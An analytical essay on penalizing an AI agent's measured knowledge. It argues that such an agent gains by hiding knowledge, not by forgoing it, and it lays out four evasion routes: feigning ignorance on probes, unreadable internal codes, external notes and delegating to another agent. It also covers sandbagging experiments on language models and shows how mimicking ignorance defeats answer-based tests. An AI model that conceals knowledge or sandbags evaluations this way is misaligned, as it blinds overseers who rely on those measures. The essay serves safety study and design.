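# How an AI agent could evade a penalty on its knowledge

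## What is a knowledge penalty, and why would anyone want one?

A knowledge penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score as its measured knowledge of some subject rises. An agent here is a system that picks actions to raise a numerical score, such as a program that steers a delivery robot or runs errands on a computer. Engineers ordinarily want an agent to know as much as possible, because knowing more usually helps it choose better. But a few writers on AI safety have argued that people would be safer if the agent never learned certain subjects, and that a good design would give it a reason not to try.

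In the simplest version the agent maximizes

R − λK

R is the task reward, the score the agent earns for doing its job. K is the reading of a knowledge measure, whatever procedure the designers use to estimate how much the agent knows about the target fact (the fact or subject they don't want it to know). The designers also choose the weight λ (lambda), a positive number that sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of measured knowledge.

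Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for finishing a round, and would earn 12 if it learned when each household is out. Suppose also that learning those hours raises the reading by 1. With λ at 5, the robot scores 12 − 5 = 7 if it learns the hours and 10 if it doesn't. With λ at 1, it scores 12 − 1 = 11 if it learns them, so learning them is the better choice. An agent under this penalty will therefore still acquire knowledge that adds more points than the penalty subtracts.

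However, K is only a measurement, and it can differ from what the agent knows. A robot that learned the households' hours while K stayed at zero would score the full 12, more than either the honest learner or the ignorant robot. This incentive is general, because a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected payoff.

### The case for an ignorant agent

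The most developed argument for keeping an AI ignorant concerns its knowledge of people. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI with a good psychological model of its overseers can work out which mistakes they tend to make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its actions. This makes it easier for the AI to hide its activity, break into a secured system or manipulate someone. The paper adds that a system which models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that uses the model against them, so an ordinary programming error might be enough to turn the first into the second.

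Their other argument is about checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit network for a new city, and people examine the plan, along with its supporting metrics and arguments, before anyone builds it. If the AI knows about transit but little about people, the plan looking good is decent evidence that it is good. If the AI also knows what people approve of, it may have found a plan that appeals to the examiners more than it serves the city. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that a higher score reveals less about what the student has learned.

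Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, starts instead from the hypothesis that an entity needs knowledge of its environment before it can have power over it. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns out to have learned a great deal about human psychology. Its owner might well want to switch it off, even if it has so far only cleaned the floor. Flint suggests that a good theory of knowledge might let designers notice such learning early, or limit a deployed system's power by limiting what it learns. He also mentions deception, since an AI that behaves well in training only to get itself deployed must first have learned that it is in training.

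*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. A policy is a rule that assigns one action to each state. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about how the environment works gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about it by learning which policy earns the most reward, or 20 bits for ten states and four actions. So an optimal policy must carry information about its environment. The theorem covers only optimal policies, under a prior that treats all the actions alike, and it leaves open what form the information takes inside the agent. The result is also somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a partly ignorant agent, because doing one job perfectly takes a limited amount of information about the world.

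Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, starts from a similar premise and proposes restricting what agents may do and keeping secrets from them, but not penalizing them for what they know. He scores an agent's impact on the world as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is what the agent actually knows (not what a measure reports) and C is control, meaning the actions open to the agent. Each is on a scale from 0 to 1. If K is zero, the first two terms are zero however intelligent the agent is, and only the effects of raw access remain. Luuk offers the formula as a schematic and supports it with plausibility arguments, so it organizes the case for limiting knowledge more than it proves it.

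Claims that an AI lacks certain knowledge also appear in safety cases, the structured arguments a developer uses to try to show that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "knowledge-limited" claims, such as the claim that a system cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside an approved knowledge base. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) rests partly on the claim that an AI with bad aims could not do unacceptable harm by scheming unless it had basic awareness of its own situation. That awareness includes knowing facts about language models and how people deploy them. The example also lists the objection that an AI without that awareness might do harm anyway.

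A serious objection comes from Taylor and colleagues (2016), who wrote that any solution which critically depends on a system's ignorance of a discoverable fact should count as unsatisfactory in the long term, because safety methods have to keep working on systems far more capable than today's. Kumar and Garrabrant concede a more immediate drawback. People mostly convey what they want from an AI through information about people, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. A transit planner that knew nothing about passengers would plan badly. Taylor's objection seems right about a design that relies on ignorance alone, but it has less force where ignorance is one safeguard among several, as in that worked example, which also relies on oversight of the AI's code and physical controls on a robot. Trust also sometimes depends on limits. AI Impacts, a group that studies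 the future of AI, points out that when you must trust another creature, it helps to know that it lacks the options that could harm you.

### The AI that does not know your basement

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an "epistemic exclusion" as a hypothetical limitation under which an AI does not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only in a restricted way that gives up some accuracy. If the AI can examine and revise itself, it should also not want to model that part, or it would fill the gap. As a test case, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asks how you would build an AI that was very good at predicting everything else in the world, but neither knew nor wanted to know what was inside your basement.

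Keeping an agent from knowing a particular fact is hard because it can often infer that fact from related ones. Say the household's electricity use jumps every night because of something in the basement. An AI that has to predict the meter reading needs some internal quantity that rises and falls with that something, but the quantity doesn't have to be labelled "basement". Yudkowsky expected that many naive designs would lead the AI to build "something that wasn't technically a model of your basement, but played the same role". In his arithmetic parallel, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime would have to avoid noticing that its digits add up to 9, which makes it divisible by 9, and would also have to avoid working out 3 times 111.

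Yudkowsky was writing about exclusions in general and did not propose a penalty, but his warning also applies to one. If K counts only what the AI stores in a recognizable model of the basement, the AI can use the substitute model to predict the meter without being penalized.

He also conceded that designers would have some practical reason for an exclusion, and that there may be "some level of in-practice exclusion that was good enough" for that purpose. Probably no one needs perfect prediction of everything else combined with total ignorance of the basement. A penalty suits this modest aim rather well, at least in theory, because designers can adjust λ to accept a little knowledge of the basement in exchange for a better forecast of the meter.

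Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes the example closest to a real use, an AI that carries out limited tasks and may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It might understand materials and machines extremely well but psychology poorly. Its builders might need, among other things, a knowledge measure good enough to tell reliably whenever the AI is modelling a human, even when it is officially modelling something that humans merely affect. A commenter on the entry doubted that people would accept so large a loss of usefulness for safety, and thought that an AI that became dangerous once it began thinking about people must already have something deeply wrong with it.

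A later forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues against the stability of any such barrier. In its scenario, an AI notices a strange block in its own thinking, cannot rule out that an enemy put it there, and removes it to check. This is only one imagined case, as its author acknowledges, but in it the AI removes the exclusion without any wish to harm the people who installed it.

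### Three kinds of knowledge measure

So far we have assumed that the designers can measure K. They could try to estimate it from the agent's predictions, internal states or actions.

The most direct method is a prediction probe, in which the designers ask the agent questions about the target fact and score the accuracy of its answers. If there are a hundred yes-or-no questions about the contents of the basement, guessing gets about fifty right, so the designers might let K rise with every correct answer beyond fifty. They don't need to understand how the agent works inside, but they do need it to answer as well as it can, and an agent that loses points for answering well has a reason not to.

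Designers who do not want to rely on answers can look inside. A representation probe is a separate model trained to recover the target fact from the agent's internal states, and some machine-learning researchers have proposed to censor those states until such a probe fails. The ideal version of this kind of measure is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, on average, to a reader with unlimited computing power. Take one fair coin under a cup, and one memory cell in the agent. Someone who has not seen the coin lacks one bit, the answer to a single evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the cell always holds 1 for heads and 0 for tails, reading it settles the matter, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the cell has nothing to do with the coin, it is 0. A cell that matches the coin nine times out of ten gives about 0.53 bits. In symbols,

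I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the coin X, and H(X|M) is the average uncertainty left after reading the memory M. A cell that always holds the *wrong* answer also scores a full bit, because a reader who knows the pattern can turn it round. A simple change of code therefore makes no difference to mutual information. It may make a great deal of difference to a real probe, which has limited data and computing power and might not find the pattern.

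The remaining option is to watch what the agent does. If a robot follows the same route whether the basement holds a piano or a swimming pool, its route gives no sign that it knows which is there. If the route changes with the contents, information about the contents must be affecting the robot's choices. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) explores a definition along these lines, in which knowledge consists in how closely an agent's performance depends on the particular world it is in. An action-based measure appeals to designers because they care about knowledge mainly for what an agent might do with it. However, it can miss knowledge that the agent has but is not using yet.

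### How far the idea has got

No developer appears to have trained a deployed system with a knowledge penalty, and the work from 2025 and 2026 explores only related ideas. When developers don't want a model to know about a dangerous subject, they change its training data or try to make it unlearn the subject afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, calls for tools that filter data before training.

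The published objective closest to R − λK comes from *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024), which describes an "oblivious agent" that tries to maximize a hidden function while minimizing its own knowledge of that function. The target fact is therefore the agent's own goal. The agent can get a score from the function but cannot look inside it. Garcia reasons that designers who dislike the agent's behavior will correct it, and that every correction teaches it something about the goal. To avoid being corrected, the agent will work out what the designers want and do that. Garcia assumes that the knowledge term tracks what the agent really knows. He ran no experiment and thought that one was probably not possible yet.

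Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, ran experiments with an objective of the same form, but to model the limits of human attention and memory. Their agents lose reward in proportion to the mutual information between their situation and their action. In two small grid worlds, heavier penalties produced simpler behavior and lower returns. So training can make an agent give up information to improve its penalized score, at least where the programmer can estimate the mutual information directly from the agent's policy.

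*Loyal Agents* (2026) trains language-model agents to negotiate on a user's behalf with a similar objective, U − λL, where U is success at the task, λ is 0.5 by default, and L is how much exploitable private information an opponent could recover from the agent's reply. The agent still has the information, but training rewards it for replies that don't reveal it. Users want this from a negotiator. But if K were measured only from the agent's replies, R − λK would be much the same objective, and would train the agent to hide its knowledge from its designers too.

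An agent under a knowledge penalty could keep its knowledge and still appear to know less in four ways. It could feign ignorance when tested on its predictions. It could store a fact in an internal code that the designers' probe cannot read. It could keep the fact in notes or behind a tool, outside the part of the system that is measured. Or it could leave the fact to another agent and follow that agent's advice.

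## Why would a penalized agent hide knowledge instead of going without it?

Feigning ignorance, inventing a code, keeping notes and relying on another agent all take effort. An agent could avoid both that effort and the penalty by never learning the target fact. Whether it would do so depends on how much the fact is worth to it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that when information can be had without effort or penalty, getting it before making a choice never lowers the expected payoff and often raises it.

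Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct given its own evidence (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Good replied that the better-informed bettor can expect to do better. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of Good's proof in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage published a proof in 1954.

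Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example. Horses A and B race tomorrow and look equally likely to win. A bet on either horse pays $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so each bet loses 50 cents on average, and a sensible bettor doesn't bet. But suppose the bettor can first hear an accurate weather forecast, and A has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain while B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. Whatever the forecast, the bettor can back the favored horse and expect ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2 = $0.25, so the forecast is worth 25 cents.

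In the general proof, the agent must choose an act a without knowing which hypothesis h is true, and its payoff is u(a,h). Before choosing, it can make an observation that will have exactly one of several possible results, e. Its expected payoff from act a after seeing result e is G(a,e), the average of u(a,h) weighted by the probability of each hypothesis given e.

Suppose first that the agent chooses without looking. Its present probability for each hypothesis is the average of the probabilities it would have after each result, so the expected payoff of an act a is

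Σₑ P(e) G(a,e)

The agent picks the act that makes this sum largest. Call that act a*.

Now suppose it looks first and sees e. It can pick whichever act is best given e. Since a* is still available, the best act must be at least as good as a*:

maxₐ G(a,e) ≥ G(a*,e)

This holds for every possible result, so it also holds on average:

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ G(a,e) ≥ Σₑ P(e) G(a*,e) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) G(a,e)

On the left is the average of the best payoffs after learning, and on the right is the best average payoff before learning. The gap between them is the value of the information. It is zero only if some single act would be best, or tied for best, whatever the observation turned up. (Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, writes the inequality the other way round in one sentence, which must be a slip.)

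Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the proof to a choice of tax policy. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state cannot produce a lower total, because the government could always pick the same regime everywhere.

### What "free" rules out

The theorem applies only to free information. Ahmed and Salow note that information is not free if getting it takes time or means missing other opportunities, even if there is no fee. On Neth's more exact definition, learning free information changes the agent's beliefs but not the acts available to it or the value it places on each outcome.

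Looking must also not change the facts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but lights it beforehand to make sure it is dry, which uses it up. The agent must be certain that it will draw the right conclusions from what it sees and then choose the best act. The possible results must also be mutually exclusive, so that the agent learns exactly which one occurred.

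The requirement that outcomes keep their value matters most for a knowledge penalty. In a case that Schwarz adapts from Bradley and Steele, you can read a crime novel or a biography, and you prefer the novel for its suspense. You can also first read a plot summary that reveals the villain. Say the novel is worth 10 to you if you don't know the ending and 3 if you do, and the biography is worth 6. If you skip the summary, you read the novel and get 10. If you read the summary, your best option is the biography, and you get 6. You'd therefore be right to turn down the summary, even though it is accurate and free.

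The theorem fails here because learning the villain's identity changes what the novel is worth to you. Schwarz observes that your enjoyment depends on not knowing who the villain is, whichever character it turns out to be.

Designers who penalize knowledge want to put their agent in this reader's position, and they could if K always matched what the agent knew. Learning the target fact would then lower the agent's score, so an agent that stood to lose more than it gained would choose not to learn it. Good's theorem wouldn't give it a reason to learn the fact, because the theorem applies only when learning carries no penalty.

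### When hiding pays

But K only measures the agent's knowledge, and the score falls only when K rises. Suppose the agent can learn the target fact through a channel that leaves K unchanged. Learning it this way does not change the score of any outcome, so Good's condition is met again, and the agent can expect to gain by using the fact. Torsell explains that Good also treated consulting a stored record as an observation, so the theorem covers looking up an old note as well as discovering something new.

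This step applies the result of Good and his successors to knowledge penalties, which they did not consider. I think it is still the main argument against relying on such a penalty. The penalty applies only to knowledge that is measured, so unmeasured knowledge remains as valuable to the agent as before.

For example, a prize worth 1 point is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent may open one. If it knows nothing, it scores 0.5 on average. The location of the prize is one bit of information. If λ is 0.8 points per bit, an agent that learns the location openly always finds the prize but scores only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it can instead learn the location in a way that K doesn't measure, and the concealment lowers its score by 0.1 points, it scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The table gives the scores for other values of λ.

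| λ (points per bit) | Stay ignorant | Learn openly | Learn and hide it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | Learn openly |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Learn and hide it |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Learn and hide it |
| 8 | 0.5 | −7 | 0.9 | Learn and hide it |

Ignorance is never the agent's best choice in this table. A heavier penalty leads it to hide its knowledge instead of holding it openly, which is arguably worse for the designers, since they could at least see open knowledge.

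To get the general rule, write v for the value of the information (0.5 in this example), k for the amount by which open learning would raise the reading (1 bit), and c for the cost of concealment. Compared with staying ignorant, learning in secret gains v and costs c, so it is better when c < v. Compared with learning openly, it saves λk and costs c, so it is better when c < λk. Hiding is the best choice when both hold:

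c < min(v, λk)

Once λk is larger than v, raising λ further doesn't affect this condition. In the box example, λk exceeds v when λ is above 0.5. If the agent lost 0.6 by concealing its knowledge, it would stay ignorant at any λ above 0.5, and the penalty would work as its designers intended. If it lost only 0.1, no value of λ would make ignorance its best choice. So designers who have already made open learning unattractive should increase the agent's loss from concealment rather than the penalty.

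The agent might also use a partial clue. A clue that is right 70 percent of the time carries about 0.12 bits, so an agent that follows it openly scores about 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 0.6, compared with 0.5 for ignorance and 0.2 for open certainty. An agent that couldn't hide anything would therefore still learn a little, and hiding would be worthwhile only if it lowered the agent's score by less than about 0.4. As λ rises, the best score available without hiding falls towards 0.5 and the gain from hiding rises, but the gain never exceeds v.

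Designers could also try to catch the agent and fine it. Let d be the chance that they catch it, and let F be everything it then loses, including the penalty it had avoided. Hiding is now the best choice when

c + dF < min(v, λk)

In the box example with λ at 0.8, dF has to exceed 0.4 to deter the agent. F must therefore be more than 4 points if the designers catch the agent one time in ten, and more than 40 if they catch it one time in a hundred. A larger λ helps a little because F includes the avoided penalty, but that part counts only when the designers catch the agent.

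Another problem with fines is that a detector sometimes accuses an agent that really is ignorant. If this happens with probability f, an ignorant agent is fined fF on average, so the expected fine is only (d − f)F higher for hiding than for ignorance. A detector that accuses ignorant agents as often as hiding ones therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer ignorance, however large the fine. The detector is also a second measure, so an agent that fears the fine gains by escaping both, although escaping two will probably be harder than escaping one.

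### Disliking knowledge and disliking its measurement

The crime-novel reader would be just as disappointed if nobody found out that she had read the summary. She resembles a knowledge-averse agent, whose score falls with what it actually knows. A measurement-averse agent's score falls only with the reading K. Suppose each agent is alone, in a place where K records nothing, with a sealed note that gives the location of the prize. At λ = 0.8, the knowledge-averse agent leaves the note sealed, because reading it would lower its score from 0.5 to 0.2. The measurement-averse agent reads the note and scores 1.

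Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game by Martin Osborne in which a player has good reason to refuse free information even though she has nothing against knowing it. Neither she nor her partner knows which of two equally likely states they are in. If her partner cooperates, she can play safe for a payoff of 2, or gamble on the state for 3 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. While she is ignorant, the gamble averages only 1.5, so she plays safe, her partner cooperates, and each gets 2. If she learns the state and her partner knows that she has, he can predict that she will gamble, which would leave him with nothing if he cooperated. He therefore chooses an option that guarantees him 1, and she gets at most 1.5.

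So she does better to refuse the information, but only because her partner would know she had it. If she could learn the state in secret, the same payoffs imply that he would keep cooperating and she would get 3. She therefore prefers secret knowledge to ignorance and ignorance to open knowledge, as the agent in the box example does at λ = 0.8.

The objective R − λK describes a measurement-averse agent. Designers would rather have a knowledge-averse one, but they can't tell the two apart by a score calculated from K. Both agents score the same where K is accurate, but the measurement-averse agent scores higher where K misses something. So if training on that score favors either agent, it will favor the measurement-averse one.

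Even if the designers got a knowledge-averse agent, it might not stay that way if it could revise itself. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI that finds it can't think about a certain subject and removes the block. The post concludes that exclusions are probably "metastable" in general, meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them. However, that AI cares about its task and its creators and, unlike a knowledge-averse agent, has no reason of its own to keep the block.

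A knowledge-averse agent would keep its aversion, because it would judge a plan to remove it by the preferences it has now. It could foresee that without the aversion it would read the note, and it now values that outcome at 0.2, against 0.5 for leaving the note alone. Yudkowsky was asking for this when he required that an AI able to revise itself should also not *want* to model the excluded part of the world.

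The scenario in *For Limited Superintelligences* still reveals a weakness. Its AI suspects that an enemy installed the block. If that were true, everything else the AI values would be at risk, so v in the rule would be enormous. A knowledge-averse agent with a λ of 0.8 will likewise read the note openly as soon as it thinks the contents are worth more than 0.8 points. Its designers could make the aversion overwhelming, but the agent would then have to avoid everything that bears even slightly on the target fact. If it were averse to knowing about the basement, for example, it couldn't look at the electricity meter.

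A knowledge-averse agent can also benefit from a fact without learning it. Ahmed and Salow defend a principle they call Conditionality, under which a rational agent makes its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. For example, a bettor could program a computer to place a bet according to a coin's material, without ever learning what the material is.

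In the boxes example, the agent could use a device that senses the prize and opens the box that holds it. The agent could already open the left box or the right one, and the device adds two options, opening whichever box holds the prize or whichever doesn't. Adding options can't make the best one worse, and here it raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. The agent learns nothing about the prize's location before the box opens, so even a perfectly accurate penalty on its knowledge would not apply to this plan, although a penalty on information that affects its actions might.

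### Rational agents that pay to stay ignorant

Good's theorem has some exceptions even when an agent doesn't dislike knowing and has no partner who might react. If these exceptions were common enough, an agent might choose to stay ignorant, and designers would have less to worry about.

Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance, you can tell its position only to within one step. One bet pays $1 if the position is an odd number, another pays $1 if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. Before you look, the chances are equal, so you should buy neither. Suppose you look when the hand is at 53. You can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the even bet appears to have a two-thirds chance of winning, and you buy it and lose. Likewise, whenever the hand is at an even number, you buy the odd bet and lose.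 Since you can work this out in advance, you should refuse to look, and even be willing to pay to avoid looking.

The example depends on the disputed assumption that you can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. If you could tell that your evidence was "52, 53 or 54", you would know that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow argue only that this assumption about perception isn't obviously false.

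Their other example concerns an attitude to risk. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Ticket A pays $5 million if the number is between 2 and 11, and ticket B pays $1 million if it is between 1 and 11. Most people prefer A. In a second version, both tickets also pay $1 million for every number from 12 to 100. B is then a certain million, while A has a 1 percent chance of paying nothing, and most people switch to B. Suppose they can find out before choosing whether the number is above 11. If it is, the tickets pay the same. If it isn't, the extra million is irrelevant and the two versions offer the same choice. People who originally chose differently in the two versions must then be open to changing their minds in one of them, and in that version they would rather not be told. Standard expected-utility theory does not allow this pair of preferences, and Ahmed and Salow take no side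 on whether it should.

Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who wrote in 2008 that they knew of only one theory of rational choice in which no one ever pays to avoid free data. That theory was Bayesian decision theory with a single, precise set of probabilities that also meets a technical condition on infinite cases. Neth argues that even this theory allows exceptions, because Good's proof requires the agent to be *certain* that it will update its beliefs correctly, and something like a stroke might prevent that. In his horse race example, a bettor who understood the forecast to mean its opposite would back the weaker horse and expect to lose $1.25. By my arithmetic, a bettor who sees more than a one-in-six chance of making that mistake should refuse to hear the forecast.

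Looking can also be a mistake when someone has predicted your choice. Schwarz describes a psychologist who works out which of two boxes you would pick without any information, and puts $1 in that one. If you choose unaided, you get the dollar. If you read a tip that you think is 90 percent reliable, you will follow it and expect only 90 cents. Designers who could arrange rewards like this would be removing the value of the information rather than penalizing knowledge. Skyrms adds that the theorem fails under evidential decision theory, on which an agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Such an agent may turn down a free look because looking would itself be evidence of a worse outcome.

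These cases don't help designers much with an ordinary target fact. If the delivery robot can read a log of when each household is out, its observation is sharp, nobody has arranged the deliveries around its ignorance, and it presumably doesn't share the lottery players' attitude to risk. The exception most likely to apply to a real system is an agent's doubt about its own reasoning. But developers will want to make the system more reliable anyway, and that would reduce its doubt.

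### Whether a trained system would follow the incentive

The argument so far assumes an ideal agent that compares its options and takes the best, which a trained system might never do. Good's theorem and the rule for when hiding is worthwhile describe what would earn the highest expected score. They are not evidence that training will produce a system that finds it. Training first has to come across the unmeasured channel, and some channels help only when several parts are in place together. For example, a secret code is useless to an agent that has learned to write it but not to read it. A system might instead stop improving once it is partly ignorant, or keep learning openly and accept the penalty.

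The agents that Wu and Sims trained did give up information under a penalty, which is some evidence that such a penalty can work as intended. But only the measured policy could carry the information, so the agents had no unmeasured channel to discover, and c in the rule was prohibitively high. Measuring how often a trained system hides what it knows would require an experiment in which hiding is possible and c is low.

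## Can questions or bets reveal what an agent prefers to hide?

Feigning ignorance is probably the easiest way for an agent to hide what it knows. It needs no code, notes or helper, only a vague or wrong answer at the right moment, so c in the rule for when hiding is worthwhile may be close to zero. But designers who use a prediction probe can choose how to score the answers, and psychologists have spent decades trying to catch people who pretend not to remember something.

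### Rewarding honest probabilities, and penalizing them

Suppose a weather forecaster reports a probability q of rain and earns q points if it rains and 1 − q if it doesn't. If she is 90 percent sure of rain, she expects 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q points. Her expected score is highest when q is 1, so she does best by claiming to be certain. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which she expects her best score when she reports the probability she actually believes.

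The logarithmic rule is a standard example. It gives the forecaster a loss of −log₂ of the probability she assigned to whatever happened. If she gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 she loses 1 bit, and if she gave it 0.25 she loses 2. When her real probability is p and she reports q, her expected loss is

L(q) = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

This curve is bowl-shaped, and its slope is zero only where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p. Any other report increases her expected loss.

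Now take an agent that is 90 percent sure there is a piano in the basement.

| Reported probability | Loss if there is a piano (bits) | Loss if there isn't (bits) | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 3.00 |

An agent that wants a small loss reports its honest probability, 0.9. A knowledge penalty reverses this incentive. Suppose K is the number of bits by which the agent's average loss falls below 1 bit, the loss anyone can get by always reporting 0.5. If the agent is honest, K is about 0.53, and with λ at 0.8 the agent loses about 0.42 points. It can avoid this penalty by reporting 0.5.

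If the designers let K go below zero, the agent does even better by reporting 0.1, which gives a reading of about −2 and a bonus of 1.6 points. An agent that knew nothing could also earn a bonus by claiming near certainty and being badly wrong half the time. Sensible designers would therefore set a minimum of zero for K.

The report of 0.1 also reveals the agent's knowledge. A single such report could be an honest mistake, but if the agent inverts its probabilities on a hundred questions, about nine in ten of the statements it calls unlikely will turn out to be true. An overseer who has the answers will notice this and can recover the agent's real probability by subtracting each report from 1. If the overseer measures K after this correction, reports of 0.9 and 0.1 both give 0.53 bits, and a steady report of 0.5 gives zero.

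### Scoring below chance

Psychologists use the same inversion to catch people who fake memory loss. In a forced-choice test, the examiner asks questions about an event, each with one right and one wrong answer, and tells the person to guess when unsure. Someone with no memory of the event should get about half of them right. On a test of 100 questions, the probability of getting 35 or fewer right by guessing is about 0.002. A score that low suggests that the person recognized many of the right answers and avoided them.

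*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a man called Randy who said he remembered nothing of his girlfriend's fatal stabbing. Forensic scientists had reconstructed the crime without telling him the details, and examiners wrote 25 two-choice questions about it. They tried these on ten forensic psychologists and dropped five questions whose two answers weren't equally plausible. Randy got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong. Someone guessing would get at least 14 wrong slightly less than 6 percent of the time.

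Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6 percent chance that the amnesia was genuine, but that figure is the chance that someone with genuine amnesia would score as badly as Randy did. The chance that his amnesia was genuine also depends on how common feigning is. Suppose half of all feigners would score that badly. His claim then has about a 10 percent chance of being genuine if half of such claims are feigned, and about a 51 percent chance if only one in ten is. The court also had other evidence, and it did not believe him. Designers who find that an agent has scored below chance would also need to account for how common feigning is.

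*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) summarizes laboratory studies in which these tests catch 40 to 60 percent of people who feign and clear about 95 percent of those who perform genuinely. About 40 percent of feigners choose wrong answers and score below chance. Another 45 to 50 percent suspect that examiners are looking for this, so they mix right and wrong answers, and their totals look like guessing.

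Orthey and colleagues tried to catch these mixers. They asked 73 people with normal vision to feign red-green color blindness over 100 trials, and compared them with simulated guessers. People who try to look random usually switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60 percent of the time instead of 50. Given one feigner and one guesser, a count of the switches would pick out the feigner 69 percent of the time. When the researchers varied how faint the colors were, the count no longer worked reliably, but the faintness affected how often some feigners answered correctly. This effect was statistically significant in 28 percent of feigners, against 5 percent of guessers. Both signals depend on people being bad at imitating chance, which a computer program need not be.

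In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the forced-choice method on three small language models that he had told to underperform on a test, which machine-learning researchers call *sandbagging*. He gave them 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten possible answers per question, so guessing would get 10 percent right. The scores for all twelve combinations of model and subject were above 10 percent, and the lowest was 15.6 percent. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse mainly because it kept choosing options near the middle of the list.

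Cacioli also told the models to pick the answer they thought *least* likely to be right. The two that had ignored the first instruction now scored as low as 2.4 and 3 percent. They could evidently recognize many right answers, but a general instruction to do badly hadn't led them to avoid those answers.

Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) followed this up by reordering the answers. Llama chose option E about half the time both before and after the change. It scored 72 percent when the right answer was at E and 4 percent when it was at A, compared with 38 percent overall when it answered honestly. An overseer could spot this kind of sandbagging from the lopsided choice of letters, without seeing inside the model. However, only one model behaved this way, and a preregistered question-by-question comparison was inconclusive.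 Cacioli suspects that the signal will become less useful as models become more sophisticated, because they may choose answers by content instead.

### The imitation argument

The people who mixed right and wrong answers suggest a general limit on tests of this kind, since an agent that knows a fact can answer as if it didn't.

Asked any series of questions about the target fact, an ignorant agent would give each possible series of answers with some probability. An agent that knows the fact, and also knows how an ignorant one behaves, can give the same answers with the same probabilities. If it does, any test based only on the answers will flag both agents equally often. In the terms used earlier for fines, d equals f, so no fine based on such a test can make ignorance the better choice.

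An ignorant agent can't imitate a knowing one in the same way, except by luck. Correct answers are therefore good evidence of knowledge, but wrong answers are much weaker evidence of ignorance.

An agent may also imitate ignorance imperfectly. If it answers 45 percent of two-choice questions correctly when it should get 50, a test of 100 questions probably won't reveal the difference. On a test of 1,000, a guesser would score that badly only about once in a thousand tries. The agent also has to know how an ignorant agent would score, which isn't always half. In the five questions that Randy's examiners dropped, one answer was more plausible than the other, so even someone who knew nothing about the crime might have gotten more or less than half of them right. A feigner who aimed for exactly half could have stood out. Designers can make imitation harder by using long tests and by keeping secret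 how ignorant agents perform on them, but these measures only work if the agent makes errors in its imitation.

The argument also assumes that the knowing agent has nothing to gain by answering better. Designers could try to give it an incentive by offering bets. A reader of Flint's work on defining knowledge suggested that an agent knows a fact if, among other things, it would bet heavily on that fact.

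If the agent that is 90 percent sure of the piano can bet s points at even odds, it expects to gain 0.9s − 0.1s = 0.8s by backing its belief. If it does this on many such questions, its choices reveal 0.53 bits about each answer, and at λ = 0.8 the penalty is about 0.42 points per question. So it should bet honestly whenever the stake is more than about half a point.

But an ignorant agent expects to gain nothing from the same bet. Any stake high enough to make the agent reveal its knowledge therefore also gives it a reason to acquire that knowledge, which cancels the designers' penalty. They might avoid this by offering a bet that the agent didn't expect when deciding whether to learn, though they could hardly do that often.

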